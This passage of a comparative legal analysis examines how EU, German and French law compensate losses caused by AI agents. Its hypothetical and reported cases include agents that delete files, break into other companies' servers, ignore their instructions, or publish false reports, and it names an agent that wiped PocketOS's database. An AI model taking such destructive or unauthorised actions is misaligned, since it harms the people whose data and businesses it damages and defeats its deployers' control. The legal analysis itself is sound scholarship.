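- In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, 2024), a shop handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back about half an hour later. A purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough.
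- In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 2025), a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary to someone else. The court held that fear or annoyance can count if the claimant proves it.

In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), the Court of Justice refused to let a company escape liability merely because someone acting under its authority had disobeyed instructions. The ruling concerned human staff, but it would be odd if a company could escape liability by replacing them with software. If courts extend the ruling to AI agents, a deployer whose agent emails private information to the wrong person couldn't escape liability just by pointing out that the agent had ignored its instructions.

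Awards under Article 82 are meant to compensate and not to punish, so many will be too small to justify a lawsuit.

### One incident, two kinds of file

Suppose a woman runs a small design company from home and keeps its accounts on the family computer. In 2027 she buys a newly released agent and asks it to free up disk space. It deletes 8,000 family photographs and the company's accounts, and she has no back-up. A specialist charges her €900 to recover most of the photographs. The company pays an accountant €6,000 to reconstruct the accounts and loses €10,000 in profit on a contract because it can't produce them in time.

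She can claim the €900 from the agent's manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. Deleting someone's only family photographs to save space looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. Her compensation might be lower if she had carelessly approved the deletion. National law determines whether she gets anything for the sentimental value of the photographs that the specialist could not recover.

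The directive does not cover the other €16,000, because the accounts are professional data and the company is not a human being. If she were self-employed without a company, she could claim in her own name, but the accounts would still be professional data. She would also lose her claim for any photographs she had used on the business's website.

The GDPR might give the family a claim. Photographs of identifiable people are personal data, so if the agent's provider was responsible for handling them and failed to protect them properly, a family member could claim for distress she can prove. The company would still have no claim. If the agent had also leaked the accounts, customers whose details were in them could claim, possibly from the company.

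### The AI Act and the withdrawn directive

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop or use AI, and authorities can fine companies that breach those duties. The Act gives victims no general claim for damages. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, thinks fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. A breach of the Act may still help a victim by supporting a presumption that the product was defective under the Product Liability Directive.

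The design company might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the directive would have helped companies as well as individuals, and covered any type of damage that national law already compensated. It would therefore not have created a claim for pure economic loss, but it could have made one easier to prove in a country that already allowed it.

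The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under Article 4, reproduced by EU Monitor, courts could also have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's harmful output. But this presumption would have applied only if the defendant had breached a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". Many of the duties in the AI Act protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company that had lost only money would often have failed this test.

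In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued the directive would have produced fragmented national rules. That objection has some force, since the proposal let each country decide which losses count. Parliament's own internal-market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Two months later Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's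 *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

Some in Parliament want to go further than the old proposal. *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* (Inside Privacy) reports that a July 2025 study for Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development, the stage where the Hugging Face intrusion began. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already contains a full set of rules.

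Soares reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal in the same debate and blamed reluctant national governments. *Commission work programme 2027* (European Commission, 2026), published two weeks later, mentions rogue AI agents hacking other systems among the challenges facing the EU. In its chapter on competitiveness, the Commission promises support for industrial AI in five sectors but no new liability rules.

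## Whether German law compensates the victims

Companies that have lost money gain almost nothing from the EU rules, so in Germany they depend mainly on the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB). A German court usually starts by asking which of the claimant's rights the defendant infringed, whereas English and American courts ask whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.

### A list of protected rights

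Under § 823(1) of the BGB, anyone who deliberately or carelessly infringes another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" must pay for the resulting damage. The other rights include patents and the right of personality, which protects reputation and privacy. A person's wealth as a whole is not on the list, so § 823(1) does not cover pure economic loss.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, made this distinction in two cases about power cuts. In 1958 it rejected a claim by a factory that stood idle after a contractor's excavator cut its supply cable. In 1964 it awarded compensation to a hatchery whose eggs spoiled when its incubators lost power, because the eggs were the hatchery's property. A German court would probably have decided *Spartan Steel* much as the English court did, awarding the factory compensation for the ruined batch but not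 for the four it never made.

German courts interpret infringement of property more broadly than English courts do. In a 1970 case, a collapsed wall blocked a canal for months, trapping one ship at a mill and keeping several barges from reaching it. None of the vessels was damaged, but the court held that the trapped ship's owner had suffered an infringement of property because the ship had become useless. The barges could still work elsewhere, so their owner received no compensation for them.

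### Six routes to compensation for lost money

Someone who has lost only money needs a more specific rule.

| Route | What the claimant has to show | Defendant's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Protective statute, § 823(2) | Breach of a statute meant to protect people like the claimant from this kind of loss | Whatever the statute requires, and at least carelessness |
| Harm contrary to good morals, § 826 | Loss caused in a way that seriously offends ordinary standards of decency | Intent, which includes foreseeing a possible loss and accepting it |
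| Endangering credit, § 824 | A false statement of fact that could damage the claimant's credit or business | Carelessness about whether it was true |
| Right in an established business, § 823(1) | Interference aimed at the business itself, where no more specific rule applies and the claimant's interests outweigh the defendant's | Carelessness |
| Contract or negotiations, §§ 280 and 311 | Breach of a duty owed under a contract, or while preparing one | Carelessness, which the court presumes |
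| Contract that protects a third party | Four conditions, including that the claimant has no equivalent contract claim of its own | Carelessness, which the court presumes |

Victims can rarely use § 826 BGB or the criminal statutes that protect people's money to claim compensation for an accident caused by software, because § 826 and most of those statutes require intent.

Courts created the right in an established business in the early twentieth century to fill gaps in the Code, and have kept it narrow. The factory in the 1958 cable case relied on this right and lost. The court reasoned that the excavator had not interfered with the factory as a business, because the same cable could just as well have supplied private homes. In 2014 the court rejected a claim by a motorway service area that lost its customers when a lorry damaged a bridge and the road had to close. But it held in 2009 that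 a single unwanted advertising email to a company can be an unlawful interference with its business. Unlike a road closure, which affects anyone who depends on the road, an email is directed at a particular recipient.

Contract law offers victims more because it routinely covers lost money. Under § 280, the claimant proves that the defendant broke a duty, and the defendant must then show that it wasn't at fault. § 311 extends such duties to people who are still negotiating, and sometimes to an outsider, such as an expert, whom the parties especially trusted and who strongly influenced the deal. A developer whose model runs unseen inside somebody else's sales agent would rarely count as such an outsider.

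### Contracts that protect outsiders, and Case A

German courts also let some people sue on a contract they were not party to. In 1965 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a daughter to sue her father's lawyer, whose delays had left him without the will he wanted. The House of Lords reached a similar result thirty years later in *White v Jones*. In 1994 the German court went further. An expert valuing a house for its seller had missed serious roof damage, partly because the seller's side had hidden it. The buyer, who had relied on the valuation, could still claim against the expert.

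The claimant has to meet four conditions:

- Bad performance of the contract exposes the claimant to much the same risk as the customer.
- The customer has an interest in protecting the claimant.
- The defendant could recognise both of these things when it made the contract.
- The claimant needs the protection, because it has no equivalent contract claim against anyone else.

The shop in Case A probably satisfies the first three conditions. The logistics firm knew where the goods were going, and the supplier wanted the shop to get them on time. But the shop can normally sue its supplier for late delivery, so it fails the fourth condition. It can't use § 823(1) either, because the goods arrived intact and a botched booking is not aimed at the shop's business.

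Commercial law still gives the shop some protection. Under § 421 of the Commercial Code, the intended recipient of the goods can enforce the sender's claim for delay directly against the carrier. This covers a logistics firm that agreed to carry the goods or sold the transport at a fixed price, but not one that only arranged it. The firm must pay unless it could not have avoided the delay even with the greatest care, so a court does not have to decide whether an AI agent can be careless.

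However, § 431 caps liability for delay at three times the freight charge. If the transport cost 5,000 and the shop lost 60,000 in profit, it could recover at most 15,000. For international road transport, a convention usually sets the cap at the freight charge itself, which is 5,000 here. The shop could recover more only if the firm had acted deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that a loss was likely.

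### When the assistant is software

The German Civil Code has two rules on harm done by people who work for someone else, and both seem at first to fit a deployer and its AI agent.

In tort, § 831 requires a business to pay for damage that an assistant unlawfully causes while doing the assigned work, unless the business proves that it chose and supervised the assistant carefully or that the damage would have happened even with such care. Unlike English vicarious liability, § 831 requires only that the assistant acted unlawfully, because liability rests on the business's own fault. Software's lack of a mind is therefore less of an obstacle. But § 831 is still difficult to apply to software because it refers to a person whom the business has appointed.

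Some German scholars would apply § 831 of the Civil Code to AI agents by analogy. A deployer would then have to prove that it had selected, tested and monitored its agent properly, which is reasonable because the deployer holds the records. Opponents answer that software is a tool, that businesses already have a general duty to control dangerous tools, and that only parliament should reverse the burden of proof. The last objection is weakened by the fact that the Code already reverses the burden for some things that aren't people, including working animals (§ 833) and collapsing buildings (§ 836). But the analogy would shift only the burden of proof, and would not add purely economic loss to the list of interests that § 823(1) protects.

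§ 278 applies between parties who already owe each other duties, usually under a contract. It makes a business answer for the fault of the people it uses to perform those duties as if the fault were its own, even if it chose them carefully. The assistant must be at fault for the rule to apply, and a program can't be at fault in the ordinary sense. Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, argued in 2018 that businesses should nevertheless answer for autonomous software as they do for human assistants, because otherwise a firm could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software. Bruce Schneier, writing from outside Germany, similarly argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that excusing companies for their AI's mistakes would give them a reason to stop hiring humans.

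Critics of the analogy argue, as Ramakrishnan does, that carelessness is hard to define for software. They also point out that § 280 presumes the business's own fault, so the customer is seldom helpless.

The disagreement therefore matters only when the deployer can prove that it did everything right and the agent still failed. Suppose an accountancy firm checks its agent thoroughly, but one wrong figure from the agent costs a client 30,000. If an experienced employee had carelessly typed that figure, the firm would owe the client that amount under § 278. Unless courts apply § 278 to agents by analogy, the firm would owe nothing for the agent's mistake. Teubner's side has the better argument, because the client paid for correct figures and had no say in who or what produced them.

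German law has already settled who makes a contractual declaration generated by a computer system. In a 2012 case about an automated flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that the company using the system makes the declaration. Lower courts have since treated harmful statements similarly, which lets them avoid both analogies.

### Deleted and copied files

Data is not a physical thing, so nobody owns it in the sense of § 823(1). But the owner of a disk may have a claim when someone wipes it. In 1995 Karlsruhe's higher regional court accepted that deleting stored data can infringe the property right in the disk. A court in Konstanz disagreed the following year, in a case about data destroyed by a power cut. The Karlsruhe view has since become the usual one. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of an engineering firm that lost data when a boy tried to install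 a game on its computer, and concentrated on how to calculate the compensation. A victim can generally claim the cost of reconstructing the data, unless that cost is out of proportion to the data's value.

In Case D, the agent deleted files on the company's own servers. If restoring them cost 150,000 of the 400,000, the company could claim the 150,000 from a deployer that had carelessly deployed the agent. It could also claim any profit it lost while the files were missing. A court might reduce the award if the company had no proper backups.

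The remaining 250,000, spent investigating what the agent had copied, is harder to recover because copying a file leaves the disk unchanged. The company could argue that the intrusion interfered with its established business. The comparison with the cut cable supports this argument, because the agent entered this particular company's systems. A single advertising email can count as such interference, so a break-in should too. If the company had to shut down its servers for weeks to check them, it could also compare them to the ship trapped at the mill.

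§ 303a of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses or alters data, and § 202a punishes unauthorised access to protected data. Both can serve as protective statutes under § 823(2), but a claimant has to prove every element of the offence, including intent. If no human wanted or knowingly accepted the intrusion, neither statute helps. A deployer could argue that criminal law already covers break-ins, and that allowing a claim for a careless one would bypass the intent requirement. The argument is reasonable, but parliament was deciding whom to punish, which is a separate question from who should pay for the clean-up. The company's claim for the 250,000 is uncertain, though stronger than it would be in England.

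Many businesses keep their data on somebody else's disks, as PocketOS did. Some scholars would protect these businesses by recognising a right to one's own data as an "other right" under § 823(1), partly because § 303a already protects data regardless of who owns the disk. The Federal Court of Justice has not recognised such a right, so a firm in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contract with the hosting company or on the right in an established business.

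### Claims against the developer

The company in Case D could also sue the developer under § 823(1), which protects business property as well as private property. A 1968 decision by the Federal Court of Justice would help its claim. The case concerned a contaminated vaccine that had killed thousands of a farmer's chickens. The court held that once a victim proves that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. The company would still have to show that the model was defective when released and that the defect caused the break-in. A developer whose earlier tests had revealed a tendency to break into systems would then struggle to prove that it was not at fault.

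Germany's new Product Liability Act won't give this company any additional claim. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the Act on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). It takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), so it was not yet in force on 5 December. Like the EU directive behind it, the government's bill covered only human claimants and data not used for work.

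The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) would let someone whose private files an agent deletes demand the money needed to restore them, instead of letting the manufacturer attempt it. The court would judge a product's safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers would therefore remain responsible for defects it introduced long after the sale.

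The DIHK, the umbrella body for Germany's chambers of commerce, warned that collective lawsuits funded by outside investors would put German companies at a disadvantage. The government evidently expected much less litigation, since it estimated that the new rules on disclosing evidence would cost the courts about €35,000 a year and companies about €26,000, which would barely cover the cost of one contested disclosure in a complicated AI case.

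### A hundred euros for lost control

Individuals whose personal details leak have a claim under the GDPR, and the Federal Court of Justice has suggested how much compensation they may receive, in a case about data taken from Facebook. Before 2021, strangers entered a huge quantity of invented phone numbers into Facebook's tool for finding friends. Whenever a number matched an account, they collected the user's public details and linked them to the number. They published data on about 533 million people, roughly six million of them in Germany.

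One user asked for at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne overturned the award because he had not shown any real harm beyond losing control of his data. On 18 November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that loss of control can be enough for compensation, even if nobody has misused the data and the victim has no particular fears. It sent the case back to Cologne and indicated that about €100 would be reasonable if loss of control was the only harm.

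The same reasoning should apply when an agent emails customers' details to a stranger. Few people would sue for €100 on their own, but six million such claims would total €600 million. The German ruling removes the requirement to prove further damage, the requirement that stopped the mass claim in *Lloyd v Google*, but each claimant must still show that their own data was affected.

### Google's false summaries

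Businesses can't use the GDPR to defend their reputations, but German courts protect them in other ways. The most important AI ruling so far is a Munich regional court's decision of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026).

In January, Google showed an AI-written overview for a search combining the name of a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered "yes" and described subscription traps, unexpected bills and frequent name changes. The software had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, and the article it gave as a main source never mentioned the publisher. The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information.

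The court granted the publisher and a related company an interim injunction covering most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It relied on § 823(1), which protects a company's right of personality, together with § 1004, which lets the holder of a right stop an interference. An order under § 1004 does not require fault.

Google argued that it was only showing what other websites contained. The court disagreed, because the AI overview used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links, noting that the feature would be much less useful if they always had to. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes this theory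 of liability as unusual, although it considers the falsehood itself ordinary.

Operators of ordinary search engines have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The judges expressed concern that giving Google the same privilege for its overviews would leave a gap in protection. The publisher could not have sued the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims, and under that privilege it often could not have stopped Google either. Because the overview was Google's own content, the court also denied the company the protection that EU law gives to businesses hosting other people's material. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained.

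That question greatly affects the cost of the ruling. Schneier estimates that Google makes 16,000 errors a second, assuming that one overview in ten is wrong. His estimate is too high because he assumes every search produces an overview, and most errors defame nobody anyway. Even so, a duty to check everything in advance would be very expensive, while a duty to respond properly to complaints would not. Google told the court that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered no evidence.

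Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's response that its overviews are designed to reflect information already on the web. Interim cases can't go to the Federal Court of Justice, so a nationally authoritative answer would need a full lawsuit.

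### The false report in Case E

A court in Kiel had reached a similar conclusion on 29 February 2024. A website that automatically compiled business information from public registers wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator blamed its software for matching the notice to the wrong company. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish through an automated process with no human check.

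The firm in Case E could use both rulings to make the deployer take down the report. The deployer might try to distinguish the Munich case by arguing that Google controlled its own model, whereas the deployer does not control the model it uses. But the operator in Kiel lost because of how it had decided to publish, and the deployer in Case E made the same decision. As in England, a developer that only supplied the model has a much better defence.

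An injunction doesn't compensate the firm for lost customers, so it must claim damages under § 824, which covers purely financial loss and requires only carelessness. A false claim that a firm is under official investigation endangers its business, and publishing one without checking it is careless. § 824 exempts someone who unknowingly passes on a falsehood from damages if they or the recipient had a legitimate interest in the information, but a deployer that made no attempt to check the report would struggle to rely on this exemption.

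The firm could also prove its loss more easily than under England's serious-loss test. A German court can estimate the amount, and lost profit includes whatever the firm would probably have earned in the normal course of business. If the firm usually loses five customers a month and lost 25 in the month after the report, the court could attribute most of the extra 20 to the report without hearing from each customer.

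## Whether French law compensates the victims

Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another person must repair it, and Article 1241 makes clear that carelessness is enough. Unlike § 823 of the German Civil Code, these articles don't list protected rights. Claimants also don't have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Lost money is damage like any other, so a French court doesn't need to ask whether a loss is purely economic.

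### Lost fares and an injured tenor

In 1965 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, let Marseille's public transport operator recover the fares it lost when a careless motorist caused a traffic jam, even though the buses were undamaged. Five years later the court upheld compensation for a factory that had stopped production after a contractor cut its gas supply. In France, the factory in *Spartan Steel* would have had a good chance of recovering the £1,767 that the English court refused to award.

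A French claimant still has to prove fault, damage and a causal link, and the courts limit claims mainly through the requirements of damage and causation. The damage must be certain, although a lost chance can qualify. If an agent fails to submit a firm's bid that had a 40 per cent chance of earning €50,000, the firm can claim €20,000.

The damage must also be a direct result of the fault. In 1958 the Cour de cassation rejected a claim by an opera manager who lost money because a driver had injured his tenor. His loss seems no less direct than the lost fares in Marseille. French judgments are short and rarely discuss such comparisons, so businesses and their insurers can't easily predict which losses a court will consider direct.

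For about a century, French courts have refused to let the parties to a contract sue each other in tort over its breach. A deployer that buys an unreliable agent must therefore rely on its contract with the seller. Unless the seller's fault was deliberate or gross, the deployer can recover only losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract, and any liability cap in the contract will usually apply.

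### Relying on somebody else's contract

Third parties to a contract can sue in tort and use the contract to prove their case. *La responsabilité délictuelle en cas de manquement contractuel invoqué par un tiers*, by Brena and Dercourt, collects the main judgments for their students at Panthéon-Sorbonne University.

In the 2006 case, a company called Myr'ho rented commercial premises and handed the running of its business to another company, Boot shop, without telling the landlords. The landlords neglected the building, so the entrance gate was blocked and the goods lift didn't work. Boot shop sued them for its lost business. They replied that Boot shop had no lease with them and had to prove some fault apart from their breach of the lease. The Cour de cassation, sitting as a plenary assembly of judges from all its chambers, ruled that someone outside a contract can rely on a breach of it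 that has caused them damage.

The plenary assembly confirmed this in 2020 in a case about an interrupted energy supply. Two sugar companies on the island of Réunion had agreed to help each other if an accident stopped one of their factories. In August 2009, a fire at a power plant cut off the energy supply to the Bois Rouge factory, which closed for four weeks. The other company processed some of the factory's cane and suffered operating losses. Its insurer covered the losses and sued the power company.

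The lower courts rejected the claim because nobody had shown that the power company was careless. The Cour de cassation overturned their decision because the company had failed to supply the energy it had promised Bois Rouge, and the insurer didn't need to prove any other fault. Rouvière (2020), in *Le tiers, le contrat, le manquement*, treats the ruling as repeating the 2006 rule. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, another law professor, subtitled his comment on the ruling "pas de pitié pour les débiteurs !" (no pity for debtors).

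This greatly helps victims of AI agents. A deployer that promised its customer a particular result breaches the contract if its agent fails to deliver it, however carefully the deployer tested the agent. Someone outside the contract who loses money as a result can sue without proving that anyone was careless, and the court doesn't have to decide whether software can be careless.

### Caps that bind outsiders

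Until 2024, someone outside a contract could recover more than the customer, because only the customer had agreed to a liability cap. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 435 FS-B* (2024) removed this advantage. An Italian manufacturer had sent packaging machines to a trade show in Paris, and its French sister company had hired the firm Clamageran, whose employee damaged one of them, to unload and handle the machines. The Paris court of appeal had awarded the manufacturer's insurer €100,000, ignoring the caps in Clamageran's terms because the manufacturer had never agreed to them.

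The commercial chamber overturned the award on 3 July 2024. It reasoned that Clamageran had accepted the job on the basis of the contract as a whole, and that an outsider who relies on a contract should not be in a better position than the customer. In December 2025 it applied the same rule to the time limits and compulsory conciliation step in an accountants' contract. It held that these terms could bind the manager of the client company, who had sued the accountants after the tax authorities pursued him personally.

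Suppose the shop in Case A lost 60,000 in profit and sues the developer of the logistics firm's agent. If it relies on the developer's contract with the logistics firm, it has to show that the developer broke a promise in that contract, and many developers promise very little about accuracy. If the contract caps the developer's liability at 2,000, the shop can recover no more than that. The 2024 ruling doesn't settle how a single cap applies when the agent harms hundreds of outsiders.

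The shop might avoid the cap by proving that the developer was careless towards the public, for example by releasing the agent despite bad test results. It would then rely on Article 1240 alone, not on the contract. The plenary assembly explained in 2020 that the contract route was meant for outsiders who couldn't prove a breach of the general duty to be careful, which suggests that those who can prove one don't need the contract and needn't accept its limits. The developer would answer that it set its price on the basis of the cap, whichever argument the shop uses. The shop's reading fits the judgments better, but the developer's point persuaded the court in 2024.

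French courts strike out some caps. In 1996, the Cour de cassation refused to apply a cap that limited the courier company Chronopost's liability to a refund of the postage. Chronopost had promised fast delivery but delivered a customer's bid too late. Article 1170 of the Civil Code now invalidates any term that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance. But in 2010 the court upheld a cap that protected Oracle, which had never delivered the software version that the car-parts maker Faurecia wanted. The cap was not trivial, and Faurecia had received a 49 per cent discount. A developer that offers a real discount in exchange for a reasonable cap should therefore be fairly safe, unless it commits gross or deliberate fault.

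### The late delivery in Case A

The shop can easily establish its claim against the logistics firm, because the firm broke its contract with the supplier and the shop lost profits as a result. If the firm carried the goods itself, French commercial law also treats the shop as a party to the transport contract, because the shop was the intended recipient.

The shop would still recover very little. Official standard terms, which apply unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing, limit compensation for delay to the price of the transport. If the transport cost 5,000, the shop could recover at most that much of its 60,000 loss. In Germany it could recover up to 15,000 for a domestic delivery. The supplier could have raised the limit by paying extra to declare a special interest in punctual delivery. Defenders of the economic loss rule would say the parties should have dealt with the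 risk this way.

The cap doesn't protect a firm that acted deliberately or inexcusably. Inexcusable fault means knowing that a loss is probable and accepting the risk without good reason. A logistics firm that kept using its agent after a long run of botched bookings might meet this test, but one unexpected error wouldn't be enough.

### Whether an agent is a thing in someone's keeping

Article 1242 makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. In 1930, in a case about a girl injured by a lorry, the Cour de cassation held that the keeper is liable without proof of fault. A keeper can avoid liability by showing that an outside event it could neither foresee nor prevent caused the damage. In 1941 the court defined keeping as the power to use, direct and control the thing. A doctor whose stolen car had killed a postman was not liable, because the thief had taken over all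 three powers.

The doctor's case would give only weak support to a deployer who argued that it had lost control of an agent that broke into a server. The thief replaced the doctor as keeper, but nobody has replaced the deployer. French law also holds people liable for harm caused by their animals, even escaped ones, although animals act on their own too.

Some things are dangerous because of how they were made. In 1956, the Cour de cassation ruled on a case in which an oxygen cylinder had exploded during a delivery. It held that a court couldn't treat the person holding the cylinder as its keeper without asking whether that person could have prevented the explosion. Courts have since sometimes distinguished the keeper of a thing's structure, usually the manufacturer, from the keeper of its use.

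In theory, this distinction suits AI agents. The developer would be liable for tendencies that came from training, and the deployer for the passwords and permissions it gave the agent. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* reports that courts are already dividing liability between designers and users, case by case, because no regime specific to AI exists. But many failures have both causes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a token with excessive powers and also chose to use it. A victim would probably have to sue both companies and let their experts argue about the cause. Hosting makes liability harder to divide, because a developer can change a model every day if it runs the model on its own servers, but can't change copies that others have downloaded.

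The Cour de cassation has also yet to settle whether software is a "thing". Article 1242 doesn't require a thing to be solid, and courts have applied it to gas and smoke. Supporters of a broad reading add that software has physical effects when it runs. Opponents reply that courts developed the rule for accidents with physical objects, and that extending it to software would make every user strictly liable for every error. This objection is serious because France has no economic loss rule and the text of Article 1242 doesn't exclude financial loss.

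### The break-in in Case D

The company in Case D doesn't need Article 1242 if it can prove fault. A deployer that leaves an agent unsupervised with hacking tools and an open internet connection has probably been careless. The company can claim the whole 400,000, regardless of whether the files were property, who owned the disks, or how it divided the money between restoring deleted files and investigating copied ones. In England and Germany, its claim for the cost of investigating the copied files is doubtful.

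The company can also sue the developer for carelessly releasing the model. If the developer and the deployer were both at fault and both contributed to the loss, either may have to pay all of it and then recover a share from the other. This protects the company if the deployer goes bankrupt. Since the company isn't relying on any contract, the liability cap in the developer's terms shouldn't limit its claim.

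Proof is the main difficulty. French claimants have less access to an opponent's documents than American ones do. Under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to preserve or establish evidence before a lawsuit begins, but the company must give a legitimate reason and can't search the developer's files at will. The company must also persuade the court that the developer's carelessness, and not only the deployer's choice of permissions, led to the break-in. If the company left an obvious security hole open, the court can reduce its compensation.

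Even so, this victim fares better under French law than under any of the other legal systems. The result doesn't depend on an analogy with unwanted emails or damaged magnetic particles.

### Three months to sue over the false report

The firm in Case E probably can't rely on Article 1240 for the same generous treatment. In 2000 the plenary assembly held that someone harmed by a statement covered by the press law of 1881 must sue under that law. A false claim that a firm is under official investigation is very likely defamation, and the 1881 law gives the firm only three months from publication to sue, compared with the year it would normally have in England. The firm's claim must also identify the offending words and the legal basis precisely, and a mistake can make the claim void.

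The firm has a good case if it sues in time. French law presumes that the publisher of a defamatory statement acted in bad faith. The publisher can rebut this by showing, among other things, that it made serious inquiries, but nobody at the deployer made any. If the court accepts that the firm lost customers, it also can't refuse to put a figure on the loss just because there is little evidence of the amount.

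A firm that misses the deadline may try to present its claim as disparagement, which means discrediting a business's goods or services. Article 1240 does cover disparagement, and the firm would have five years to sue. The firm could therefore sue over a report that officials are investigating its products long after the deadline for suing over a report about the firm itself. The distinction makes little sense for the victim, since either report may drive customers away.

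### A reform that stalled and a directive running late

In March 2017, the justice ministry published a plan to rewrite French civil liability law. It would have limited strict liability for things to tangible things, excluding software. It would also have reduced compensation for victims who failed to take reasonable steps to limit their losses, unless they were physically injured. French tort law doesn't generally require victims to take such steps, so the company in Case D can hire expensive investigators with less risk of losing part of its claim than under the plan.

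The same plan would have let outsiders with a legitimate interest in a contract rely on its breach, but only within the contract's limits. The commercial chamber adopted much the same solution in 2024, but Parliament has never enacted the reform. In December 2025 Houlié, a member of the National Assembly, asked the government in a written question, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, whether it would revive the reform together with the EU's new rules on defective products.

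Those rules are also behind schedule in France. Rossi and Morales (2026), in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, found that France had taken no legislative step by the end of 2025, and thought a delay realistic given its unstable government and its record with earlier directives. The justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris bar on 27 January 2026. Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*, reviewed it for the bar and found two gaps that matter for AI agents:

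- The draft didn't explicitly cover the destruction or corruption of private data.
- It didn't deal explicitly with companies that make software components for other companies' products, such as the developer of a model inside somebody else's agent.

Kowalski recommended asking the ministry to fix both. He argued that naming component makers would help victims when the main manufacturer is insolvent or impossible to identify, and would help companies agree in advance on who bears which risk.

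On 25 November 2026 the government presented a new bill to adapt French law to EU rules in many fields (Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*). The bill has 52 articles, and parliament had still not adopted the previous bill of this kind, according to actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. Even if the new bill contained the product-liability changes, parliament could hardly pass it before the 9 December deadline.

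A delay in passing the law that implements the directive would harm victims less in France than in Germany. A directive doesn't normally give one private party a direct claim against another, so someone whose agent deletes her family photographs can't simply sue the manufacturer under it. But a French court should interpret the existing product-liability articles in line with the directive as far as their wording allows, and she can also sue under Article 1240 if she can prove carelessness. She would still lose the directive's help with proof.

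### How differently the countries decide the same cases

*Pure Economic Loss in Europe* (Bussani and Palmer, 2003) provides the best evidence on whether France is really more generous. Bussani and Palmer gave the same hypothetical cases to specialists in the law of thirteen European countries and asked how their courts would decide them. The cases did not use the term "pure economic loss", because some legal systems don't recognise it and lawyers in the others disagree about what it means. In a group of "cable cases", Bussani and Palmer varied the kind of loss to find where each system stopped allowing compensation.

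Bussani and Palmer (2009) describe the countries' approaches as "liberal", "pragmatic" or "conservative". France is in the liberal group, along with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Greece. England's approach is pragmatic and Germany's is conservative.

French and German courts nevertheless reach the same result in several common situations. Both compensate the owner of eggs that spoil in a power cut. Both let someone who loses an inheritance through a lawyer's carelessness sue that lawyer, and both can protect a house buyer who relied on a careless valuation made for the seller. The German court has to find a contract that protects the buyer, while the French court can apply Article 1240 directly. If a cut cable stops a factory without spoiling anything, the factory is better off under French law. The comparative survey *Recovery for Economic Loss in the European Union* finds that European legal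 systems give purely economic interests less protection overall, so a general clause doesn't by itself give lost money the same protection as injury.

France's experience still counts against Cardozo's argument, because its courts have compensated lost money for generations without exposing ordinary businesses to ruin. But French law requires damage to be certain and direct, which has helped to limit claims, and most past accidents had a limited number of victims. A flaw in an agent used by 10,000 businesses would test those limits much more severely. Since 2025 France has also allowed group actions over every kind of loss, so many small claims could now reach court together.

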